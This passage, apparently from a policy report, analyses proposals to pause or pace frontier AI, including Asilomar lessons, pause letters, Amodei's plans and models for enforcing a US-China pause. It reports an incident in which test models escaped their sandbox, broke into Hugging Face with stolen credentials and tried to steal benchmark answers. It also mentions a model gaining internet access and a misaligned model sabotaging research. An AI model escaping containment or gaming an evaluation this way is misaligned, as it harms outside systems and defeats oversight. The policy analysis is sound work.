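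The Soviet Union was a more worrying rival. In the 1970s it began a secret programme to apply genetic engineering to biological weapons, although it had signed the 1972 treaty that bans them. The pause on open research probably did little to help that programme, because it lasted only seven months and deferred few experiments. Still, the claim that the pause was "universally observed" can only apply to scientists whose work others could see.

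Laboratory tests could answer much of the question of whether recombinant DNA was dangerous because the fear was specific, and researchers could check whether bacteria with viral DNA infected mice. Nanotechnology researchers could also test one material at a time, but there were thousands of materials and early results often disagreed. The danger of gain-of-function research depends on human mistakes, how well an altered virus spreads among people and how governments respond, and no safe experiment can measure all three.

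### Criticisms of Asilomar as a model

People who want scientists to take responsibility for AI often point to the original Asilomar conference, though historians admire it less than they do. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI at the same centre and afterwards published 23 principles.

Critics of Asilomar object first to who took part. Russo's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes the participants as "an elite group" of scientists, policymakers and journalists. Most of them did work that the rules would limit. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists were making public policy and making it in private. The charge of privacy is a little unfair to the organizers, who had invited the press, but the journalists could only report the decisions, not help make them.

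The organizers also concentrated the agenda on accidental escape, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. The historian Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), argues that this turned a political question into a technical one that only biologists could answer. She also thinks that commercial competition, as well as new evidence, drove the later relaxation of the rules. The Soviet programme strengthens the first criticism. The second is harder to judge because evidence of low risk and pressure from industry increased at the same time.

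Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argued in 2015 that Asilomar set a bad example by letting experts decide which questions the public should worry about. They pointed to later quarrels over genetically modified crops, which concerned matters the meeting had hardly touched. Broader participation would have taken longer, but it was possible. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, delayed higher-containment work at Harvard and MIT for about seven months while a panel of local residents heard evidence. The panel let the work go ahead with extra safeguards.

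Asilomar is also limited as a model because the danger turned out to be small, so the scientists' rules could have looked wise even if they were inadequate. It is good evidence that a small field can pause and then organize itself, but weak evidence that self-regulation can contain a serious threat, because the biologists' rules were never tested against one.

### What AI shares with these cases

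AI resembles recombinant DNA in that leading researchers warned about their own field before any catastrophe. Few companies train the most capable models, so the people who would have to agree to a pause could again meet in one room. Nanotechnology involved thousands of companies, too many for such a meeting.

AI's funding and timing are very different, though. Public funds are a tiny part of AI spending, so no agency can do what NIH did in the 1970s, and a pause on federal grants would reach even less of the work than the 2014 pause did. AI companies also have customers, investors and foreign competitors. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, Berg advised scientists at public institutions to work out rules with the wider public as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field. By that standard, AI is well past the best time to set rules, and whether companies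 would keep to a pause depends on enforcement.

AI also lacks a reliable form of containment. In 2023 Anthropic modelled its "AI Safety Levels" on the levels biologists use for dangerous germs, and a developer can run a model on isolated computers, much as a laboratory keeps germs behind airlocks. But AI has no equivalent of the weakened bacteria that die outside the laboratory, because a stolen copy of a model works as well on the thief's computers as on the developer's. The agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped during a test, which resembles a laboratory leak.

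Some AI safety research, like gain-of-function research, can create the danger it is meant to study. Researchers have to give a model some freedom to find out whether it will attack other systems, and some deliberately train models to deceive so they can study how deception arises. This work is fairly safe with a small model, and researchers learn things they could not learn otherwise. The danger grows with the model's abilities, so a funder would have reason to require containment before paying for such work on frontier models.

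The polyoma experiments could also give a more lasting answer than a test of an AI model can. K-12 remained the same weak laboratory strain, so a reassuring result in 1979 was still useful a decade later, and NIH could relax its rules permanently. AI companies replace their models within months with more capable ones, so a regulator who relaxed the rules after one reassuring test would need new evidence for the next model, and perhaps new kinds of test.

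## Proposals to slow AI and what they would do with the time

Supporters of a slowdown often point to earlier pauses in biology. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), the open letter that made a pause in AI a public issue, lists gain-of-function research and human cloning among the technologies on which society has "hit pause". Later proposals differ in what developers would have to stop, when they could resume, and what safety researchers would do in the meantime.

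### The 2023 letter

The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. They wanted every leading developer to take part and outsiders to be able to verify the pause. They also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute said that the pause would not affect other AI research or products already on the market, and that very few organizations could train such models. In the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*, Russell complained that some people had misread the letter as a ban on AI research.

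The best-known call for a pause asked for both a slowdown and funding for safety research. Companies would spend the six months writing shared safety protocols with independent experts. Outside auditors would check the protocols, which were meant to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Governments would set up regulators, track large pools of computing power, and provide "robust public funding for technical AI safety research".

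Tegmark's institute, which had published the 2015 letter, also published this one, and Russell signed it. In 2015 both men had denied wanting to slow AI down and had argued that research would have the answers ready if it started early enough. By 2023 they thought research was falling behind. The 2023 letter gives two reasons for going further: the planning that advanced AI requires "is not happening", and companies are in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their makers can understand, predict or control. The signatories also quoted OpenAI's statement that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increased their computing power, and said that this point had come.

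More than 31,000 people signed the letter, including Musk, Bengio and Acemoglu, who has used an economic model to argue for adopting a dangerous technology slowly. No company paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. If that was true, the first months of a pause would have stopped little at OpenAI, the leading company, while its rivals could have caught up with GPT-4 without violating the pause.

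The six-month length also had little to do with how long the work would take. More than three and a half years later, nobody has protocols that make a frontier model safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The words "at least" allowed for an extension, but the signatories did not say what should happen if the protocols were not ready. Yudkowsky, who thought that alignment might take several decades, wrote that the letter did not go far enough.

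### Bans that end when the research is done

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second call for restraint, this time with conditions instead of an end date. The statement, quoted in a newsletter from the research group Center for AI Safety, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Five Nobel laureates signed it, and the institute now counts about 134,000 signatures.

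This statement includes no request for research money, but it depends on safety research more than the 2023 letter does. Scientists can reach a justified consensus on safety only through research, so without that research the prohibition never ends. The condition about public support also addresses Haggstrom's complaint that nobody has asked the world's population for its consent.

The prohibition would not affect any existing product, which probably helped it attract so many signatures, but it would be hard to apply because nobody can say in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence. A company trying in good faith to obey the ban could improve its models a little at a time and find out afterwards that it had broken it. A limit on the size of training runs is cruder but easier to check.

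Yudkowsky and Soares want limits of that kind everywhere. In June 2015 Soares said that the call to action was not to stop doing AI. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whichever country built it. They suggest that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and that governments should outlaw publishing research on more powerful AI methods. Their institute has since drafted an international agreement, Plan S, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce such limits and people could keep using today's AI.

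Their halt would last until someone knows how to build a superintelligence safely, which might take decades. They think alignment is possible, but that today's researchers are nowhere near solving it and that handing the work to AI is reckless. They suggest using some of the time to make people more intelligent, so that smarter researchers can work on the problem. If they are right about how hard alignment is, neither funding more research of the present kind nor pausing for a year or two would achieve much.

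A ban on publishing work that makes AI more powerful would also cover some safety research. It would have stopped the inventors of RLHF from publishing it, for example.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the employees' statement

Anthropic, a leading AI company, had pledged to stop training any model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe, according to the news site Semafor. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. An executive explained that it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's policy therefore no longer set a fixed link between safety research and the pace of development.

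In July, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's live systems while OpenAI was testing them on a cybersecurity benchmark. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a more capable research prototype. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the models escaped from their closed test environment and found a previously unknown software flaw that let them reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to enter Hugging Face's systems and try to steal the benchmark's answers. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it with the test. OpenAI shut the prototype down and restricted access to it.

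Several outside experts thought the models might have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company had promised to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI did not confirm this at the time.

The incident can support either answer. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI could study what went wrong, so it was the kind of error Wildavsky thought people should learn from. Tighter containment might have prevented it without delaying new models. But OpenAI had already tried to contain its models, and it learned of the break-in late. The same failure with a stronger model could do far more damage before anyone noticed.

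*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by AI company employees, followed on 28 July and now has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The signatories warn that AI may soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They say society "may need the option to buy time" and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development.

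The signatories want research on how to slow AI, such as how to verify that a rival has reduced its training. In Carlsmith's terms, they want to supply the missing factor, capability restraint. They do not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

Having the tools would keep open the option of using them later, but that option is worth little to someone who will never use it, and the statement doesn't specify what conditions would trigger their use. Ilya Sutskever, who signed the statement and heads the company Safe Superintelligence, added in a personal comment that pacing works only if countries do it together, and that a bad version could make things worse.

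### Amodei's first essay

In September Amodei called for slower development now, going further than the employees' statement, which he had signed. He had thought the 2023 pause pointless because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. But he wrote that he had become convinced that the risks require "not just investing in risk prevention, but pacing the rate of capabilities advancement". He heads a company that spends more on safety research than most, and his position directly rejects the argument that research alone is enough.

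He gives two reasons. The first is that AI progress has sped up sharply since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, a better model speeds up research, which then produces a still better model. He thinks that, if left alone, this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

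His second reason is the Hugging Face incident. In his account, the agents behaved like a fanatical group, with some sacrificing themselves so that the rest could succeed. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same tendencies could hijack computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Milder incidents had happened at Anthropic and elsewhere, so he would not treat this one as one company's failure.

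His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the testing organization METR, the kind of access that employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, and they help to assess its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some agreements between competitors raise legal problems.
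3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone and has begun working with such evaluators. The evaluators do not directly slow development, but without them outsiders could not tell whether a company that claims to be pacing itself is doing so. They also do a kind of risk research, since they study models and training methods that outsiders rarely see.

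The political scientist Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk responded favourably. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would tend to preserve its lead, and Amodei promises time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Amodei's argument could still be right, but his interests are a good reason to have someone else set the speed.

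### The White House Accord

The American government's response was much closer to the argument for research. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes. The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed that developers of frontier models should have four layers of protection:

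1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment and keep it from breaking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest.

None of these layers limits the pace of development or sets aside money for safety research. The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies should police themselves. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) suggests that the companies had already adopted several of the practices, and that such controls had not kept OpenAI's model off the internet before the Hugging Face break-in.

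Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An auditor who is free to report that a model is unsafe would be useful in any slowdown. But under the accord, a company that receives such a report has only promised to fix the problem and is not obliged to stop training while it does so.

### Amodei's second essay

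Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a law. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or to use one internally. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. The fourth principle is a speed limit on AI that improves AI. The fifth is pacing the frontier as a whole, and for this he favours blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

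He would let states pass stricter laws, and companies that obeyed the federal law could still be liable for harm caused by carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points but doubts the premise that careful management can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic's strategy of leading the race and setting a good example encourages others to race.

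Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This promise is weaker than the one the company dropped in February, which required it to be certain of safety before going past the threshold.

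Under the most concrete proposal, a company that finishes a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself, which could grow over time. Anthropic has also delayed the training of its next model by about six weeks.

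Apart from any delay, the rule could help safety research. Anthropic's wait applies only to capabilities research, so its safety researchers would have the new model, the company's best research tool, to themselves for the first two weeks. This would be a small, brief case of differential technology development, and it would help only if the company gave those researchers enough computing power to use the time.

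Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that waiting 14 days per model generation would add little time. If Anthropic is six generations away from losing control, and all progress stops during each wait, the total delay is 6 × 14 = 84 days. By the same method, waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months.

These sums are too generous, because capability researchers keep working during the wait with their older models. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to allow for this, and gives these median estimates:

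| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research would continue. At the rate of learning Gan assumes, a four-week delay would remove about 8% of later danger and a five-month delay about 35%, so the legal version would reduce the danger much more than the voluntary one.

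Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. Lifland is less critical and thinks even the 14-day delay has some value and is useful practice.

### The AI Futures Project's options

"Pacing" can mean almost any of these proposals. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) argues that the idea is popular because AI is moving so fast, but hard to put into practice because "no one knows what that means". As a result, supporters promise benefits that pacing might not bring, and opponents accuse them of having goals they do not have. The AI Futures Project has done the most to quantify the idea. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published eight days after the employees' statement, sets out four options. Lifland and colleagues disagree with the employees' claim that the tools for pacing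 are missing. They believe the US government could already require companies to slow down, though preparation would make the rules better and cheaper.

The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers. Taken literally, that requirement would leave none for safety research. Lifland and colleagues see the pause as a stopgap until there are rules under which training can resume.

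A second option sets minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research. For example, a company might have to use at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Compared with the full-speed company in Gan's model, this would cut capability research by at least 90% and multiply safety research by five. It would also give customers more compute than before, whereas in Gan's main scenario the best source of extra safety compute was the customers' share. Gan was trying to keep AI arriving on schedule, while the AI Futures Project wants it to arrive later.

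A company could try to pass off capability research as safety research, as Ren and colleagues found with benchmarks. To discourage this, Lifland and colleagues would have companies publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company has less reason to hide capability work there if its rivals can read it. But any useful discovery it makes there would also help everyone else build stronger models.

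The third option limits which models can do AI research. Companies could use only models that had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier for this work. If a company finished a new model every three months, its researchers would always be using a model three generations behind its newest. This would slow recursive self-improvement and delay the point when a misaligned model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. Unlike Amodei's wait, it could also slow safety research, unless that research were exempt.

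The fourth option is a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors would estimate the risk each company creates, and the government might require each company to keep its risk of causing an existential catastrophe below 1% per month. This limit is loose, since a company that used all of it would create a risk of about 11% over a year, and three such companies would together create a risk of about 30%. Still, a ceiling would reward a company for choosing a safer method, even one that was ten times less efficient, and would let it move faster when it had strong evidence of safety.

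Lifland and colleagues consider the ceiling the ideal policy if a government could run it well, but it needs reliable estimates of risk, which researchers can't yet produce. By December Lifland was arguing against basing the pace of AI development on such estimates for now. He objects on the same grounds to Amodei's plan to block models whose safety has not kept up. Both the ceiling and Amodei's plan depend on research that a slowdown is supposed to allow time for.

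*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a version that needs less judgement. Companies would log every job on their computers, sort the jobs by purpose, and publish the totals, which an auditor would verify. They would then limit capability research to 15% of their compute, a cut of about three quarters for an illustrative company that starts at 64%. Any work that improves capabilities would count towards the limit, even if it also improves safety, so a company would have to weigh a project like RLHF against its ordinary capability research.

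Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosion of AI progress by a year. A cap alone would let a company use all the freed compute to serve customers. In Gan's comparison, doing this wasted most of the benefit of a pause. A minimum share for safety research, as in the August proposal, would prevent this.

Lifland now recommends going further than any of these options. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. He and Amodei agree on evaluators, testing and waiting periods, but not on whether to stop first.

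### Delay and safety research in each proposal

The table shows how each proposal would affect safety research. "Adds" means the proposal comes with more research or better conditions for it, and "depends" means the restriction can work or end only if research succeeds.

| Proposal | What developers would stop | What would end it | Effect on safety research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 letter | Training models stronger than GPT-4 | At least six months | Adds: shared protocols and public funding |
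| 2025 statement | Building superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | Depends: no consensus without research |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Large training runs and research on stronger methods, worldwide | Knowledge of how to proceed safely | Depends on a breakthrough, but would restrict some current work |
| Employees' statement | Nothing yet | Does not apply | Adds research on how to slow AI |
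| White House Accord | Nothing | Does not apply | Neither: it covers controls and audits |
| Amodei's waiting period | Using new models to improve capabilities | 60–90 days per model, or longer | Adds: safety researchers can use the model first |
| Temporary pause | Improving frontier models | New rules for training | Replaces it for a time, if all compute goes to customers |
| Compute shares | Most capability research | No fixed date; the shares change with measured capability | Adds: 25% of compute |
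| Nine-month lag | Using recent models for AI research | Nine months per model | Could slow it, without an exception |
| Monthly risk ceiling | Anything that exceeds the ceiling | Evidence that the work is safer | Depends: assessors must be able to measure risk |

Only the pause that sends all compute to customers would replace safety research with delay, and its designers want it to be brief. The other proposals would not satisfy Atkinson, but they do not fit the view that their supporters want to stop AI instead of making it safe.

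The proposals differ more in how firmly they specify what the time must be used for. Amodei writes that developers must use the time they gain wisely, but sets no minimum for safety research. After Anthropic's first temporary slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that they were a good first step and that companies needed to use the time for "serious preventative controls, which still seem to be missing".

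Some of the time would go to politics. Amodei wants to use part of it for public debate about how society uses AI. Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would spend it on replacing their cap with something more durable, such as the Plan S agreement. Negotiating a longer slowdown first is sensible for people who expect alignment to take many years, because the research would not be finished within a year, but a year might be enough to negotiate a slowdown that lasts until it is.

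## Whether a slowdown can be enforced and ended

Every plan to slow AI depends on enough developers holding back for long enough. Critics object that China would not stop, and that a careful company that stops first would lose its place to a careless one. They also fear that a pause would end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities, or never end.

### How long America could stop alone

In June 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). If China kept developing AI during a long American pause, the pause would mostly change who builds the dangerous system.

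*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The AI Futures Project assumes a lead of 4 to 8 months.

A leader can, however, stop for longer than its lead before the follower catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. Suppose the follower's own research moves it 1 unit a month and learning from the leader adds 4, so it keeps pace with a leader moving at 5 units a month. If it is six months behind, the gap is 30 units. Once the leader stops, the follower has less to learn as the gap closes, so it needs (30/4) × ln(1 + 4/1), or about 12 months, to catch up. It would need six months if all its progress came from its own research.

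Gan takes the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, and calculates that about 81% of the follower's initial progress must then come from the leader. Nobody has measured that share for China. These figures also imply that the follower's own research is very weak, equal to what 1.7% of the leader's compute would achieve. If its research is stronger than that, it may catch up in less than 12 months.

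In Gan's model, the chance of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and spends the freed compute on safety research, the chance falls to 29%. If both pause for 12 months, it falls to 27%. The lone pause is almost as effective because Gan assumes that whichever country finishes first also ends the danger from the other's programme, for example by intervening against it. If the follower is instead able to finish its programme, the lone pause lowers the chance only from 99% to 94%.

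Some domestic rules make a catastrophe more likely when a rival is racing. A monthly risk ceiling raises the chance from 80% to 97%, and a rule that researchers may use only older models raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end of the race, when its models are most dangerous and the follower can catch up. If a company instead keeps capability research at 5% of compute and safety research at 25% throughout, the chance falls to 41%.

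A government can also gain time by slowing the follower. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader adds about three months to the time it takes to catch up. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which is roughly the aim of chip controls, adds a little over one month. A delay by the leader can also protect its lead as well as shorten it. Anthropic, for example, delayed training its next model partly to improve the security of its model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

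None of this is an argument against a pause that China joins. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue by the essayist Scott Alexander, a supporter proposes a joint pause and an opponent keeps objecting to a unilateral one. The exasperated supporter would rather discuss whether China might refuse, or agree and then cheat.

### Why a joint pause gets harder to keep

Cheating becomes easier the longer a joint pause lasts. In Gan's main example, two countries agree to stop capability research for 36 months, but their compute keeps doubling every six months. Extra compute has diminishing returns, so the speed at which they could do research doubles only once a year. A country that cheats late in the pause needs to make the same progress as one that cheats at the start, but it can do so faster.

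The later the follower cheats, the faster it catches up. When both countries have equal compute, the follower is six months behind, and neither learns from the other, catching up takes 4.4 months if the follower cheats at the start, 2.4 months if it cheats after a year, and 1.2 months if it cheats after two years. In the main example, where the follower's own research is much weaker, the times are 12, 8.6 and 5.7 months.

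The other country has to detect the cheating and restart its own research within that time. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that cheats and gets away with it receives 3.2, and one that is caught in time ends up in a race. If *c* is the chance of being caught in time, cheating does not pay as long as

*c* × 1 + (1 − *c*) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

which is true if *c* is at least 32%. Inspectors who detect cheating at a rate of *m* a month have a chance of 1 − *e*^(−*mw*) of detecting it within *w* months. To reach 32%, *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*, so the required rate rises as the catch-up time shrinks.

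Inspection also costs money. Gan sets each country's cost at 27*m*, where *m* is the monthly rate. Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement compared with a race, so neither will pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or 5.6% a month. That rate deters cheating only if the catch-up time is at least 6.9 months.

| Month of the pause | Time a cheat needs to catch up | Detection rate needed, per month | Worth paying for? |
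| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12 months | 3.2% | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 3.7% | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 4.4% | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 5.4% | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 6.7% | No |

The agreement can hold until month 18.9. After that, inspections good enough to deter cheating cost more than the agreement is worth, even though neither country has visibly gained on the other.

Negotiators therefore cannot set an inspection standard at signing and leave it alone. Inspectors who take ten months to detect cheating are fast enough at the start but would be too slow a year later. At each review date, the countries need to tighten the standard, add safeguards or bring the restart forward.

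Halving the cost of inspection would keep the agreement going to month 31.8, when the planned restart is too close for cheating to succeed. Doubling the cost would prevent the agreement from starting. The limit falls to month 10.9 if either a country needs two months to restart its research after an alarm or compute doubles every three months instead of six. The effect of faster compute growth suggests that an agreement should restrict new chips as well as training, because the catch-up time would stop shrinking if research capacity stopped growing. The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a five-year pause, which would need either much cheaper inspection or a restriction on new chips.

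The general pattern is more convincing than the dates, because the dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. If governments believed the scenario's 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, a country that caught another cheating would rather keep waiting than restart. Its threat to restart would not deter cheating until safety research had made a race less dangerous, so the agreement could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If governments thought the chance was 28%, they would gain so little from the agreement that it would lapse almost at once.

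A 32% chance of detection also leaves a cheater with a 68% chance of success. To keep that chance below 10%, a government would need a detection rate of about 19% a month from the start, more than three times the rate either country would pay for.

Countries that are closer rivals have less time to respond. At the original inspection cost, the two countries with equal compute could not start an agreement because they had 4.4 months to respond and needed 6.9, but they could start one at half that cost.

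### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks but have not agreed to slow down. In mid-September 2026, Bessent said the United States was open to discussing shared risks, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*. Later that month, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

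*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development.

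Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" but gives no details. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports an interview in which Bessent described a narrower agreement, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He also said that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. That same week, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips.

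These contacts give some support to the case for negotiation. A joint pause would need the alert channel and the exchange of testing methods, and both governments accepted them while competing hard. But incident alerts are a small concession, whereas a pause would require each government to let the other inspect its data centres. Lifland advises pausing first and then negotiating, partly to show China that the United States would make a real sacrifice. No government has tried this, so Bessent and Lifland are both guessing how China would respond. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

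### When a careful company stops alone

American companies face the same problem among themselves. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes two broad plans. Plan A is to work for a global pause, which Alexander hopes would last decades. If that fails, Plan C is for the most careful companies to pause together for as long as their lead over the nearest careless company allows. They would "burn the lead" on alignment research, then release a superintelligence just before that competitor could build its own.

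Plan C is the late pause Bostrom describes, except that it can last only as long as the company's lead over a competitor. That lead might be only two months, or six. At the rate of progress Gan assumes when all freed compute goes to safety research, two months would remove about 30% of the remaining danger and six months about 65%. Research on such advanced models might go faster, as Bostrom expects, but even then the company would have little time to recover if it pursued the wrong approach.

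Alexander argues against the view that careful companies must stop now whatever others do, and that their employees should resign. He calls this SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". He prefers Plan A, but thinks SURA ruins the chances of Plan C and does little or nothing for Plan A. Decker (2026) makes a related economic argument in *Three Points About AI Safety*, an essay sponsored by the AI company Mechanize. Safety measures take money and time, and only a company with a lead and some market power has enough of both. If the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up, and the resulting competition would push everyone to take more risk.

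The alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving replies that a company can stop alone without giving up for good. The plan that Irving (2026) defends in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* runs roughly as follows:

1. A frontier company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller capability experiments too.
2. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors.
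3. It moves the affected staff to alignment and to products instead of dismissing them.
4. It invites other companies and governments to join and to improve the definition.
5. If nobody follows, it resumes training.

This answers much of Alexander's objection, because the company loses only the months it spent waiting and keeps its staff, its income and the option of Plan C. Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the test would have to be short. A short test is also a weak signal, since competitors could wait for it to end.

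Irving also disputes that a promise to pause if others do is easier to obtain than a pause. A company that makes such a promise has to act later on ambiguous evidence about its competitors, which companies rarely do. This is a fair point, but it also applies to his own plan, since the company has to judge whether others have really followed before resuming.

In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the practical differences are smaller than they look, because many of the same actions help both plans. He accepts that extreme forms of SURA could harm Plan C. He also accepts that a global pause may well not happen, which he considers Alexander's best argument. But he thinks a company needs a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone.

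### OpenAI's pauses and the antitrust suit

OpenAI has stopped some of its work twice. Its announcement of 18 August 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cites the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company was also moving resources to safety. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026) describes the pause as two weeks without some kinds of reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards), which is narrower than some headlines suggested.

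The next pause was shorter but broader. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company now trains frontier models without a live internet connection, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

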